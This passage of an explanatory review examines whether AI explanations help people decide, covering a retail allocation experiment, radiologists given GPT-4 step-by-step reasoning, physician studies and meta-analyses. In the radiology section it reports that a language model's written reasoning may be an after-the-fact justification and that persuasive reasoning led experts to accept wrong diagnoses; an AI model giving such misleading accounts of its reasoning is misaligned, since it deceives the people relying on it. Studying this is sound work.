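Peer involvement, rather than transparency, could explain the result. If so, allocators might have accepted the three-week average just as readily had their colleagues helped to design it. According to Brown, the researchers concluded that both factors were needed: allocators accepted the opaque model more because peers had helped to build it and because they couldn't question its reasoning.

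Testing that conclusion would take four groups, and the experiment compared only two:

| | Peers helped to build it | Peers did not help to build it |
|---|---|---|
| Staff can follow the calculation | Not tested | Three-week average |
| Staff can't follow the calculation | Machine learning model | Not tested |

The table is based on the assumption that peers had no similar role in developing the three-week average, as the researchers' explanation also seems to be. With only these two groups, the result could come from peer involvement, opacity, or both. Even a study with all four groups would need to use the same model in each, because the two algorithms also used different data and methods.

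If peer involvement raises acceptance by itself, a company can involve staff in building a transparent tool without losing acceptance. If acceptance also depends on opacity, the company has to weigh it against the risk that staff will miss mistakes in a model they can't examine.

Trust based on colleagues' involvement makes staff more willing to accept bad recommendations as well as good ones. If Tapestry's model had been badly wrong about a new product line, that trust could have cost the company money.

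### How much did the quality of the models matter?

A better model could raise sales without any help from opacity. It could even raise acceptance, since staff are more likely to accept recommendations that look sensible. An invented example shows how two different causes can produce the same sales:

| | Sales if staff followed every recommendation | Effect of changes by staff | Actual sales |
|---|---|---|---|
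| Equally good models: transparent | 1,000 | −60 | 940 |
| Equally good models: opaque | 1,000 | −20 | 980 |
| Opaque model better: transparent | 1,000 | −60 | 940 |
| Opaque model better: opaque | 1,040 | −60 | 980 |

In both cases, staff sell 40 more handbags with the opaque model. In the first, the difference arises because their interference does less harm with the opaque model. In the second, their interference does equal harm with both models, but the opaque one was better before they interfered.

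DeStefano and colleagues compared the opaque model with a transparent one that had "a similar level of performance". Brown's article says that overruling the transparent model led to worse results when the two models performed at similar levels. If the recommendations were equally good, the difference in sales must come from what staff did with them.

However, it is hard to show that two stock algorithms are equally good. Suppose the rule suggests five handbags, the allocator sends three, and the store sells all three. Researchers can't observe whether the store would have sold the other two, so they have to estimate unmet demand to judge the rule's suggestion. Staff overruled the transparent rule more often than the opaque algorithm, so the rule's measured quality depends more on such estimates.

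Two models can also be equally good on average but make different mistakes. The three-week average probably did worst around promotions and holidays, when allocators could expect it to be wrong. The machine learning model's mistakes may have been harder to predict. If so, staff had more to gain by correcting the transparent rule, which makes it more striking that they did worse with it.

The matching could also have worked against the staff by leaving out the cases where overruling the simple rule was most worthwhile. If the researchers looked only at situations where the rule did as well as the machine learning model, promotions and holidays probably made little difference in those situations, so an allocator's knowledge of promotions would have been of little use there.

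If stores in both halves of the experiment drew on the same supply of a handbag, a large shipment to one half would leave fewer bags for the other and could cause stockouts there. Assigning each product to a single algorithm across all stores would avoid this.

A better-controlled test would give all allocators the same recommendations from the same model, just as both groups of Siemens workers saw identical scores, and tell only some allocators how the model worked. Peer involvement would also have to be the same for both groups. Retailers could run such a test in live work, using a rule that staff didn't already know.

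### A simple model is not the same as an explained one

Tapestry's transparent tool was an interpretable model, meaning one simple enough for a person to follow from start to finish. The weights in a three-week average are the model itself, so they show exactly how it works. The other studies mostly added an explanation to a model that stayed opaque. LIME's weights, for example, only approximate a complicated model, so they can misrepresent what it did.

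Some researchers prefer interpretable models for this reason. Babic and Cohen (2023) call common explanation algorithms "insincere-by-design" because the algorithms produce their reasons after the fact. They consider these explanations of little value to policymakers who want automated decisions to be transparent, and propose interpretable models instead. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, makes a similar argument, calling it "problematic" to build a second model to explain the first (quoted in The Next Web, 2020).

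The Tapestry result doesn't refute this argument. Babic and Cohen want explanations that truthfully describe how an algorithm reached its decision, and the three-week average fully met that standard. The experiment suggests that a truthful explanation can still fail to improve users' decisions.

The result also doesn't show what would have happened if Tapestry had added explanations to its machine learning model. A list of factors might have led allocators to tell themselves the same kind of story. If the screen showed that a holiday had raised the forecast, an allocator might decide that this year's holiday would be quiet. But the list might also have shown them that the model had already accounted for the holiday, which would have kept them from adjusting for it again. Only a comparison of the same model with and without the list could show which effect is larger.

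Some systems fall between these two kinds. The melanoma AI in the 2024 study based its diagnosis on the visual signs it detected, but a dermatologist couldn't follow how it detected them.

### What other retailers found

Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues ran field experiments on pricing at the online fashion retailer Zalando and found that human changes to an algorithm's prices can also reduce profits there. The changes varied widely in quality, and those the researchers could predict would do badly did the most harm. A company might therefore do better to block the worst changes than to hide the algorithm's workings from everyone.

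Two further studies found that giving managers more information helped. Managers at the fashion chain Zara set sale prices with advice from a software tool, and were more likely to overrule it when they had too many recommendations to check. According to IESE Business School, Zara then gave managers feedback on the revenue they had earned and made it easier to interpret. Those who had overruled the tool most began to follow it more.

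The other study, *Can Providing Algorithmic Performance Information Facilitate Humans’ Inventory Ordering Behaviors?*, describes two field experiments with managers who ordered stock. Telling them how well the algorithm performed improved their orders, and negative information helped more than positive information. The researchers attribute the improvement partly to managers following the algorithm more and partly to their thinking harder about their orders. The information helped most with products that had low sales and high uncertainty, conditions similar to those in which Tapestry's staff did worse with the transparent rule.

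The managers in both studies learned about results, not about how the algorithm worked, so these findings are compatible with Tapestry's. They also suggest that allocators who overestimate their understanding might benefit from a record of how often past changes to the recommendations led to stockouts. An allocator who is sure that tourists caused last week's sales might learn something from that record, but learns nothing from seeing the weights again.

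## Radiologists given a language model's written reasoning

A language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, can write an argument for its answer in ordinary sentences. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested such arguments on radiologists. Those who saw a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning were more accurate than those who saw one with little or no explanation. But the AI was also right slightly more often when it wrote out its reasoning, which could account for much of the gain.

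### Three ways to present a diagnosis

The participants were 101 radiologists in the United States with an average of 13.6 years of medical experience. Each diagnosed 20 patients from the Image Challenge, a series of teaching cases in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. For each patient, they read a description of about 55 words, looked at one or two CT or MRI scans and typed a diagnosis.

The researchers randomly assigned 24 radiologists to work without AI. The others saw advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats, each produced by a different instruction to the model:

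| Format | Radiologists | Instruction to GPT-4 | Average length | Cases GPT-4 got right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare diagnosis | 24 | "Diagnose the patient." | 63 words | 75% |
| List of five diagnoses | 30 | "Diagnose the patient by listing and explaining diagnoses." | 209 words | 65% (first diagnosis), 80% (any of the five) |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 23 | "Diagnose the patient and explain step-by-step." | 189 words | 80% |

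One patient was a 59-year-old woman with a painful right eye that had been blind for years. Scans showed a mass in the eye socket and many more in the liver. She had a melanoma of the eye that had spread. Spitzer and colleagues show what each group read about her:

- The bare diagnosis was cancer that had spread, probably from the eye and possibly from a melanoma.
- The list put metastatic carcinoma first, followed by four other diseases, with a sentence or two on how well each fitted. It didn't mention melanoma.
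- The step-by-step version diagnosed metastatic melanoma of the eye and gave six supporting points. One was that years of blindness suggested a long-standing disease in that eye.

The "bare" diagnosis in this example came with two sentences of reasons. Spitzer and colleagues describe the explanations in this format as absent, very brief or a paraphrase of the case. Because the experiment compares long explanations with short or missing ones, it may understate how much an explanation adds to a diagnosis given without one.

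### More accurate with reasoning, but not with a list

| Comparison | Difference in accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Bare diagnosis and no AI | +5.0 points | −1.8 to 11.8 |
| List and no AI | +2.5 points | −4.0 to 9.0 |
| Reasoning and no AI | +12.2 points | 5.3 to 19.2 |
| Reasoning and bare diagnosis | +7.2 points | 0.3 to 14.2 |
| Reasoning and list | +9.7 points | 3.2 to 16.3 |

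The gain of 7.2 points over the diagnosis alone is about one and a half extra correct answers out of 20. The interval ranges from almost zero to nearly three extra correct answers.

The list of five diagnoses also included written reasons, and it was longer than the step-by-step version, but radiologists who saw it did no better than those who saw only a diagnosis. So written reasons don't help in every format. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that seeing five options discourages doctors from thinking of others. A simpler possibility is that the list's first diagnosis was wrong more often than the single diagnosis in the other two formats.

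GPT-4 alone did better than every group of radiologists. Its step-by-step diagnoses were right 80% of the time, so the group given its reasoning must have scored below 80% and the group without AI below about 68%.

### Did the reasoning help radiologists catch errors?

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps physicians find and correct the model's errors. If so, radiologists with reasoning should have followed fewer wrong diagnoses than radiologists with the bare diagnosis. They didn't:

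| Share of diagnoses that radiologists followed | Bare diagnosis | List (first diagnosis) | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis right, explanation right | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
| Diagnosis right, explanation wrong | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |
| Diagnosis wrong, explanation right | 25.0% | 63.3% | No cases |
| Diagnosis wrong, explanation wrong | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

Radiologists followed about 30% of GPT-4's wrong diagnoses when it gave its reasoning, and between 25% and 31% when it gave only the diagnosis. Reasoning outperformed only the list. The evidence is thin because GPT-4 was wrong about only four patients in the reasoning format and five in the diagnosis-only format.

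LMU Klinikum (2026), the hospital where several of the researchers work, says that short answers and lists without elaboration can encourage misplaced confidence. The rates support this for lists but not for short answers.

Radiologists who saw the list of diagnoses often accepted the first one when it was wrong, even when the list included a better one. The correct diagnosis was second in three of the seven cases where the first was wrong.

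The reasoning group also followed correct diagnoses slightly more often when the explanation contained errors than when it didn't. This suggests that radiologists didn't decide whether to trust a diagnosis by how well it was explained. They may have recognised the correct diagnosis once they saw it named.

### How much of the gain came from better diagnoses?

At Siemens, workers with and without heatmaps saw identical scores, but in this study each instruction to GPT-4 produced its own set of diagnoses. GPT-4 diagnosed 15 of the 20 patients correctly in the bare format and 16 in the reasoning format. That difference of one patient is 5 percentage points, which is large compared with the total gain of 7.2 points.

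By a rough calculation from the published rates, the average radiologist followed about 13.3 of the 15 correct diagnoses shown without reasoning (89%) and about 14.8 of the 16 shown with reasoning (92%). The difference of about 1.4 answers equals the reasoning group's whole gain. At an 89% rate, that group would still have followed 14.2 correct diagnoses, so about 0.9 of the extra answers came from GPT-4 being right once more and about 0.6 from radiologists accepting correct advice more readily. The 0.9 probably overstates the contribution of the better advice, because some radiologists would have got the extra patient right even with wrong advice.

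The difference in diagnoses was one patient in 20, which could easily be luck (p = 0.705), especially as Spitzer and colleagues used a setting that adds some randomness to GPT-4's answers. They treat the better diagnoses as a benefit of asking for step-by-step reasoning. If that benefit is real, it would also matter to a hospital choosing an instruction for its AI.

They ran two checks to separate the format from the model's accuracy, with different results.

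The first was a regression that held constant whether the diagnosis and the explanation were correct. Reasoning still had an advantage, with the odds of a correct answer about 1.7 times as high as with the bare diagnosis (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 2.5), enough to raise a radiologist's accuracy from 70% to about 79%. This is the best evidence in the study that the reasoning itself helped. However, the regression estimates how much reasoning would help if its explanations were correct as often as the short ones. Long explanations have more room for mistakes, and radiologists using them in a hospital would see those mistakes too.

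The second check included only patients for whom the diagnosis and explanation were either right in all three formats or wrong in all three. The published percentages imply that eight patients remained.

| | No AI | Bare diagnosis | List | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on these patients | 77.6% | 89.6% | 95.8% | 94.0% |

Reasoning had no significant advantage over the diagnosis alone here. The difference was 4.4 points in favor of reasoning, with an interval of roughly −1 to 10 if we treat every answer as independent, which is compatible with both no effect and the full 7.2 points. These patients were also easier to diagnose than average, which left less room for improvement.

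Spitzer and colleagues point out that this check removes patients for whom the AI's help made more of a difference. That is a fair objection, but for those patients it is impossible to separate the effect of a better explanation from that of a better diagnosis. The list did worst of the three AI formats overall, but slightly better than reasoning on the eight patients. Its poor overall result may be due more to its wrong first diagnoses than to any general drawback of lists.

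The researchers could easily have run a better-controlled experiment by showing another group the same step-by-step answers with everything after the diagnosis deleted.

### Could the groups have differed in skill?

With only 23 to 30 radiologists in each group, the reasoning group could have ended up with better radiologists by chance. Spitzer and colleagues therefore adjusted for experience, expertise, computer skills and familiarity with medical AI. The reasoning group's lead over the group without AI grew to 15.1 points (7.0 to 23.2). Its lead over the group given only a diagnosis was 7.0 points (−0.9 to 14.9), which was no longer significant at the usual level (p = 0.081). Its lead over the group given the list was 3.9 points (−3.9 to 11.7).

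The last two figures may be mislabeled, because the paper also gives 7.0 points, with the same interval, for a comparison with the group without AI. If 7.0 and 3.9 are really the leads of the bare diagnosis and the list over no AI, then reasoning led the bare diagnosis by 8.1 points and the list by 11.2. Either way, reasoning's lead over the bare diagnosis remains 7 or 8 points after the adjustment, so differences in background probably don't explain it. It is unclear whether the adjusted lead is statistically significant.

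Another analysis controlled for the time radiologists took, the length of their answers and the length of the AI's text. The lead of the step-by-step answers over the bare diagnosis fell to 2.5 points. This result is hard to interpret because the step-by-step answers were three times as long as the bare ones, so controlling for length removes much of the difference between the formats.

### Why a written argument differs from a heatmap

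Written reasoning can supply medical knowledge that a heatmap, which only marks part of an image, can't. In the example of the woman with melanoma, the step-by-step answer included the fact that surgeons often remove an eye with severe melanoma to relieve symptoms and confirm the diagnosis. A radiologist who had forgotten this could relearn it from the answer, whatever they thought of the AI.

Such knowledge may help even without an AI diagnosis. In *Multi-step retrieval and reasoning improves radiology question answering with large language models*, a radiologist answered 104 questions, first unaided and then with relevant passages from a medical reference site. Accuracy rose from 51% to 68%. This was one person answering the same questions twice, so practice may have contributed. But the result shows why a gain from written reasoning doesn't have to come from understanding the AI. In the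 study by Spitzer and colleagues, a textbook paragraph about the suggested disease might have helped as much as the model's reasoning, but the study had no group that could test this.

A model's written reasoning also may not describe how it reached its answer. A language model generates text one small piece at a time, based on how likely each piece is to follow the text before it. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that simply asking a model to explain its answer therefore doesn't guarantee that the explanation is the true reason for it. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026), a test of language models on 150 medical exam questions, reports that even when a model answers consistently, its reasoning may be an after-the-fact justification.

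In the melanoma example, GPT-4 wrote the diagnosis in its first sentence and the six supporting points afterwards. The written points therefore can't have led it to the diagnosis. They are arguments for an answer it had already given.

Doctors can still use an argument of this kind. If a colleague says that a pattern of liver masses fits melanoma, the claim is true or false regardless of how the colleague thought of melanoma. But the doctor loses a way to notice that the AI went wrong, such as a heatmap that highlights a collarbone. This may partly explain why text was the riskiest format for wrong advice in Kayser and colleagues' chest X-ray experiment.

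### The same diagnosis with and without reasons

Xu and colleagues' study of primary care physicians avoids the main flaw in the radiology experiment. One AI model diagnosed the skin disease and a separate language model, GPT-4V, wrote the reasons, so adding reasons didn't change how often the AI's diagnosis was right.

The physicians' accuracy improved by 8.1 points less with the written reasons than with the prediction alone. The difference was not significant (95% confidence interval from 20.7 points less to 4.4 points more). The interval makes a large benefit from the reasons unlikely for these physicians, but it is compatible with a small benefit, and so with the lower end of the range for Spitzer's radiologists.

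The timing of the advice may matter. Xu and colleagues counted physicians who were right only on images that the AI also got right, a sign that they were deferring to it. When physicians saw the AI's answer before making their own diagnosis, the share of such physicians grew most when the AI gave written reasons, by 19 percentage points. But the researchers split 153 physicians among eight conditions, about 19 in each, so a few people could have produced the increase.

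Reasons may help more when the reader can check them immediately. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) used questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. People got 72.5% right with a language model's reasons and 48.5% with its prediction alone, while the model got 60%. With the reasons, they also recovered from 47.5% of the model's errors, the highest rate of any format tested. These questions contain the information needed to answer them, so a reader can check each step of the argument against the text, whereas a radiologist has to check it against a scan and years of medical knowledge. The participants were answering test questions rather than doing expert work, so the result is weak evidence of how much radiologists would gain.

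### Newer models and more persuasive reasons

The radiologists used a version of GPT-4 from February 2024, which is now several generations old. The published article dates the experiment to late 2025, but LMU Munich lists a preprint with the same results from March 2025, so the experiment must have taken place earlier.

Two studies published in August 2026 used newer models. Neither report describes a group that saw the same answers without reasons or sources, so the studies can't measure the effect of explanations, but they do show how experts respond to good and bad support for an answer.

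AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* describes a study led by Jiyoung Song at Seoul National University Hospital. Ten readers judged 100 chest imaging cases with suggestions and written reasons from GPT-5 or the older GPT-4o. GPT-5 was right 76% of the time and GPT-4o 27%, but GPT-5 had the advantage of working from radiologists' descriptions of the images, while GPT-4o worked from the images themselves.

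Better-written reasons made readers less likely to reject correct suggestions, but each step up in quality also raised the odds of accepting a wrong one by 71%. In one case, the AI mistook a solitary fibrous tumour of the pleura, the lining around the lungs, for another tumour, a synovial sarcoma. Its persuasive argument scored 4 out of 5, and four of five readers accepted the diagnosis. Readers with more expertise accepted fewer wrong suggestions.

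In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested an AI, Llama-4 Scout, that supported its answers with passages from guidelines and textbooks. Forty-six physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 questions alone. They then saw the AI's answer and its sources, judged whether each source supported the answer, and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

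| | At least one source seemed to support the AI | No source seemed to support the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, AI right: switched to the AI's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Physician right, AI wrong: kept own answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Relying on the sources was reasonable, because the AI was right 93% of the time when most of the physicians who rated a question found a supporting source, compared with 66% when they didn't. It was a problem when a source seemed to support a wrong answer, which can happen when a passage discusses the right disease and drug but lacks the fact needed to answer the question.

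The table doesn't prove that the sources changed anyone's mind. Physicians rated the sources after seeing the AI's answer, so those who already found the answer convincing may have judged its sources more generously. The figures for wrong advice are also based on only 48 decisions. Chanda and colleagues propose an experiment to test whether sources change physicians' minds. Researchers would pair right and wrong answers with sources that support the answer, contradict it, or only mention the topic, and would show some physicians no sources.

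A newer model than GPT-4 should make fewer wrong diagnoses for radiologists to catch. But if its reasoning for the wrong ones is also more persuasive, the Seoul results suggest that radiologists will accept more of them.

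## What pooled studies show and why results differ

A meta-analysis combines many experiments to estimate an average effect. The meta-analyses of people working with AI have found little evidence that explanations improve decisions on average. But two of the largest compare people who have AI with people who don't, so they can't isolate the effect of explanations. An average near zero can also mean that explanations helped in some experiments and did harm in others. Researchers have proposed several reasons for the conflicting results, but each fits only some of the experiments with experts.

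### Gains over people without AI

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The experiments used very different tasks and measures, so the researchers put every result on a common scale, Hedges' g:

g = (average score with AI − average score of the comparison group) ÷ standard deviation of individual scores

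If individual accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a g of 0.5 is a gain of 5 points. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than the person alone or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). Explanations made no significant difference to either result, as the averages in Vaccaro and colleagues' supplement show:

| | AI with explanation | AI without explanation |
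|---|---|---|
| Number of results | 142 | 228 |
| Compared with people alone | 0.62 (0.51 to 0.73) | 0.65 (0.52 to 0.78) |
| Compared with the better of person and AI | −0.25 (−0.43 to −0.06) | −0.21 (−0.41 to −0.01) |

The brackets show 95% confidence intervals. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers may want to focus less on explanations and more on questions such as how to divide work between people and AI.

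The evidence is too indirect to support that advice. Some of the experiments tested AI both with and without explanations, but the averages mix those comparisons with differences between unrelated studies. The selection rule also excluded some of the most useful experiments, because it required results for people alone, the AI alone and the two together. Senoner and colleagues' experiments with factory workers and radiologists would not qualify, because neither had a group working without AI.

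The averages also don't rule out a small benefit. A rough calculation from the first comparison puts the difference between AI with and without explanations between −0.20 and +0.14 standard deviations. If the standard deviation is 10 points, that is a range from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 1.4. The individual results also varied far more than chance would produce, so the average is a poor guide to any particular tool.

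In October 2026, the same researchers released a second meta-analysis, on generative AI, the kind that writes text or makes images (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, *AutoAnalysis*). They used AI agents to find the papers and extract the numbers, and the agents will keep adding new studies. The first release pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53), and this gain was larger when the AI gave an explanation (p = 0.002).

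This gain is measured against people with no AI, so it includes the benefit of the AI's answer and doesn't isolate the effect of explanations. The studies with explanations may also differ from the others in many ways. Suppose doctors improve by 0.7 with a strong model that explains itself, while crowd workers improve by 0.3 with a weaker one that doesn't. The 0.4 difference would look like the effect of explanations, even if the doctors would have gained just as much from the answers alone. Crowd workers did gain less from AI in these studies (p < 0.001), so part of the apparent benefit of explanations could come from who took part.

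Vaccaro and colleagues call this part of their analysis exploratory and did not correct for the number of factors they tested. A p-value of 0.002 would still be significant after a standard correction for up to 25 tests, so differences between the studies are a bigger concern than chance.

The 2026 result also doesn't show that explanations have improved since 2024, because the two meta-analyses share almost no studies and the 2026 one excludes studies of simple predictive models and studies in which researchers simulated the AI. It doesn't include the fraud experiments, the Siemens experiment or the chest X-ray experiments with drawn arrows.

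### Pooling the right comparison

*A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) found no effect of explanations on performance compared with AI predictions alone. This comparison is better evidence on the effect of explanations than either of the larger meta-analyses, but Schemmer and colleagues describe their work as an initial synthesis. It also predates the Siemens, melanoma and hospital experiments, which supply much of the evidence on experts.

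A newer meta-analysis, Haag's *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (2026), covers 4,589 participants. It compares decisions made with explainable AI to unaided decisions, so it can't isolate the effect of the explanations either.

### Whether the user can check the answer

Fok and Weld argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation improves decisions only if it lets people verify the AI's answer. For example, if an AI draws a route through a maze, anyone can trace it to see whether it reaches the exit much faster than they could solve the maze. A list of the features that led the AI to choose the route would reveal more about the AI but be less useful for checking whether the route works.

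On this account, an explanation helps by making the AI's answer easier to check. Siemens workers had about 10 seconds per board. If searching a whole board properly took 30 seconds, they would have to take the AI's score partly on trust, unless a heatmap let them check the suspicious corner in 3 seconds.

Several of the results fit the idea that explanations help when people can check them. Siemens workers and people answering law school admission questions could check the AI's reasons on the spot, and both groups did better with explanations. Fraud analysts and Tapestry's staff could see what a score or forecast was based on but couldn't tell whether it was right, and neither group clearly benefited.

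Checkability explains the radiologists' results in Senoner and colleagues' experiment less well. A heatmap can lead a radiologist to a visible lesion, but it can't prove that the rest of the lung is clear. The heatmaps should therefore have helped on X-rays with lesions, but the radiologists' whole gain came from X-rays without them.

After an experiment, researchers can also easily conclude that a successful explanation must have been checkable. A stricter test would measure how long people take to verify an answer with and without each explanation, then use those times to predict which explanations will improve decisions.

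### Whether there is anything left to add

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) argue in *Explanations are a Means to an End* that an explanation can be useful even if it doesn't make the answer verifiable. For example, a warning that the AI is unreliable doesn't show whether a particular answer is right, but it could lead a doctor to rely more on information about the patient that the AI doesn't have.

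They start from the fact that software calculates an explanation from the case data and the AI's prediction. A perfect reasoner who already had both would learn nothing from it. Explanations can therefore help only because people are imperfect and overlook information in front of them. Guo and colleagues propose measuring three things:

- The *theoretic value* is how much better a perfect reasoner would do with the case data than by knowing only how common each outcome is. It shows how much there is to gain from telling cases apart.
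- The *human-complementary value* is how much of the useful information in the case data is missing from the decisions people already make without the explanation.
- The *behavioural value* is how much people actually improve when they get the explanation, which is the explanation effect.

Suppose 15 of 100 purchases are fraudulent, so approving all of them gives 85 correct decisions. If a perfect reasoner could get 95 right from the data, the theoretic value is 10 points. If a perfect reasoner who saw only the analysts' own decisions could get 93 right, those decisions already contain most of the useful information, and the human-complementary value is the remaining 2 points. Even an excellent explanation would then add little to what the analysts already know.

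Guo and colleagues applied these measures to earlier experiments with laypeople:

| Task | Explanation | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | Heatmap of important words | +10 points (7 to 13) |
| | Two similar reviews | +8 points (4 to 11) |
| | Random heatmap | +7 points (3 to 10) |
| Judging whether book reviews are positive | Four types | 0 to +1 point |
| Judging whether beer reviews are positive | Four types | −2 to 0 points |

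People were poor at spotting fake reviews without help, so they had plenty of room to improve. But they were already good at judging whether a review was positive, and most of the explanations contained almost no information that their own decisions didn't already reflect. Guo and colleagues say their method would have predicted the failure on this second task before anyone ran the experiment.

The random heatmap is a problem for this account because it contained no useful information about the review, yet it produced most of the gain. The real heatmap did only 3 points better, a difference that could be due to chance. A simpler reason for the gain is that the AI was right 87% of the time and unaided people only 51%, so anything that made people follow the AI more was likely to improve their accuracy.

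Guo and colleagues also worked through a medical example, in which a physician uses patient data and a chest X-ray to decide whether to order a biopsy. The researchers derived the decisions by applying a rule to radiology reports, rather than collecting them from physicians. The data contained useful information that these decisions missed, but none of LIME, SHAP or example cases supplied much of it on its own.

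The framework is most useful as a check before an expensive experiment with experts. Researchers could first have a few analysts make decisions without AI explanations and estimate how much useful information the analysts miss. If the analysts miss very little, the researchers could choose a different task.

### The effort of using an explanation

Even a useful explanation takes time to read. Boyacı, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt, in *Beyond the Black Box*, built a mathematical model of a person who has limited attention and doesn't know how good the AI is. In the model, a good AI is always right, while a positive prediction from a poor one tells the person nothing. When the AI flags a defect, the chance that there really is one is:

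chance of a defect = μ × (1 − θ) + θ

Here μ is the chance of a defect before the AI gives its answer, and θ is how likely the person thinks it is that the AI is good. The explanation matters because it changes θ. Suppose 14% of boards are defective and an inspector thinks the AI is as likely to be good as poor (θ = 0.5). A flag then implies a 57% chance of a defect. That chance rises to 83% if a convincing explanation raises θ to 0.8, and falls to 31% if a strange one lowers θ to 0.2. The inspector then decides how much effort to put into examining the board.

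*Beyond the Black Box* makes four main predictions:

- Explanations that reveal little make the work less tiring but don't change accuracy or how people rely on the AI.
- Explanations that reveal more improve accuracy by reducing overreliance, but they also increase underreliance.
- Explanations make more difference when people have less attention to spare, when the task is complex enough, and when the stakes are lower.
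- More revealing explanations can demand extra effort just when people need them most, which is when they are short of time, have a complex task and doubt the AI.

The fraud experiments give some support to the idea that explanations take effort to use. Analysts took about 10 seconds longer per purchase with SHAP, not counting escalations, and did not make better decisions. But Siemens workers were no slower with heatmaps. A red patch on a heatmap probably takes less effort to use than a list of six factors, and it may save effort by shortening the search.

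The model's predictions about reliance fit the results less well. In Senoner and colleagues' study, radiologists with heatmaps accepted correct advice more often and overruled wrong advice less often, so underreliance fell and overreliance, if anything, rose. The model predicts the opposite for revealing explanations. The results from the simulated chocolate factory fit the model better, because misplaced boxes led people to reject correct advice.

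Fatigue is harder to judge from these experiments. The melanoma studies' senior author suggested that explanations could help prevent it, but the model predicts they can also cause it. A direct test would follow experts through whole shifts with and without explanations.

### Explanations that persuade whether or not the AI is right

An explanation can also make an answer more convincing without making it easier to tell whether the answer is right. In *Rams, Hounds and White Boxes*, Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues (2023) call it a "white-box paradox" when explanations meant to help users have no effect or do harm. They tested for this paradox in two experiments with doctors.

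In the first, 12 radiologists looked for injuries in 240 knee scans with advice from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. They gave their own answer before seeing the AI's for half of the scans, and saw the AI's answer from the start for the other half. In each half, 60 of the 120 scans came with a Grad-CAM heatmap.

In the second, 44 cardiology residents and specialists diagnosed 20 patients from ECGs, recordings of the heart's electrical activity. The simulated AI was right 70% of the time. Every doctor saw its answer, gave a diagnosis, read an explanation and could then change the diagnosis. A cardiologist had written the explanations and made 40% of them wrong or not fully relevant.

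| | No AI | AI's answer | Answer and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knee scans, doctor answers first: less specialised | 77% | 84% | 73% |
| Knee scans, doctor answers first: more specialised | 81% | 85% | 80% |
| Knee scans, AI answers first: less specialised | – | 81% | 83% |
| Knee scans, AI answers first: more specialised | – | 85% | 86% |
| ECGs, doctor answers first: novices | 45% | 63% | 67% |
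| ECGs, doctor answers first: experts | 66% | 68% | 69% |
| ECGs, AI answers first: novices | – | 83% | 82% |
| ECGs, AI answers first: experts | – | 82% | 82% |

Explanations had no significant overall effect on accuracy in either experiment (p = 0.095 for knee scans and 0.081 for ECGs). Accuracy fell most among radiologists who gave their own answer before seeing the AI's, from about 85% with the AI's answer alone to 78% when a heatmap was added (averages of the two groups, weighted by size). When doctors saw the AI's answer first, explanations changed accuracy by no more than 2 percentage points.

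The evidence that explanations persuade doctors comes from those who answered correctly before seeing a wrong answer from the AI. In both experiments, these doctors were significantly less likely to keep their answer when they also got an explanation. Cabitza and colleagues conclude that the heatmaps made radiologists trust the AI more, whether it was right or wrong.

But persuasion can't explain the whole drop on knee scans. The radiologists and the AI were each right about 80% of the time. If heatmaps had made radiologists switch to the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong, their accuracy should have fallen to about 80%, but it fell to 78%. With only 12 radiologists, the remaining gap is small enough to be chance.

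The ECG experiment may have encouraged trust in the explanations. The first five patients all came with a correct AI diagnosis and explanation, to avoid putting doctors off the AI at the start. The explanations always came last, so some changes could reflect a second look at the ECG.

Other results with doctors are mixed. In Kayser and colleagues' chest X-ray experiment, highly rated text explanations made people more likely to accept wrong advice. But explanations did not increase the AI's influence on the doses that intensive care doctors chose. Outside medicine, Siemens workers with heatmaps overruled more of the AI's errors. Explanations can therefore persuade people to accept wrong advice, but they do not always do so.

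### Learning when to trust the AI

People may need practice before they can use explanations well. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, examined the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues. The typical experiment had a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on whether people's answers were right. Only ten papers included conditions with such feedback.

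Berger and colleagues compared people using AI with the better of the person alone and the AI alone. The combination tended to do better when people received both explanations and feedback (g = 0.30, 95% credible interval −0.18 to 0.48), but did worse when they received explanations without feedback (g = −0.31, −0.48 to −0.11). They found no evidence that feedback mattered when the AI gave no explanations. They suggest that explanations help mainly when people can use feedback to learn how reliable the AI is.

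This idea is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. None of the papers randomly assigned who received feedback, so other differences between the experiments could explain the result. Only 24 results come from people who received both explanations and feedback. According to the supplement to Berger and colleagues' paper, these results come from four of the ten papers, and the tasks included judging product reviews and identifying leaves.

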